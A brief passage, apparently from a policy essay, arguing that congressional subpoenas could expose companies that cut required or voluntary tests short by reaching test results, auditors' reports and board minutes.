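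The new Congress can still issue subpoenas without the president's consent. Committees could use them to obtain test results, auditors' reports and the minutes of the boards that received them. A company that had cut a test short then couldn't count on keeping that secret, even if no law had required the test.
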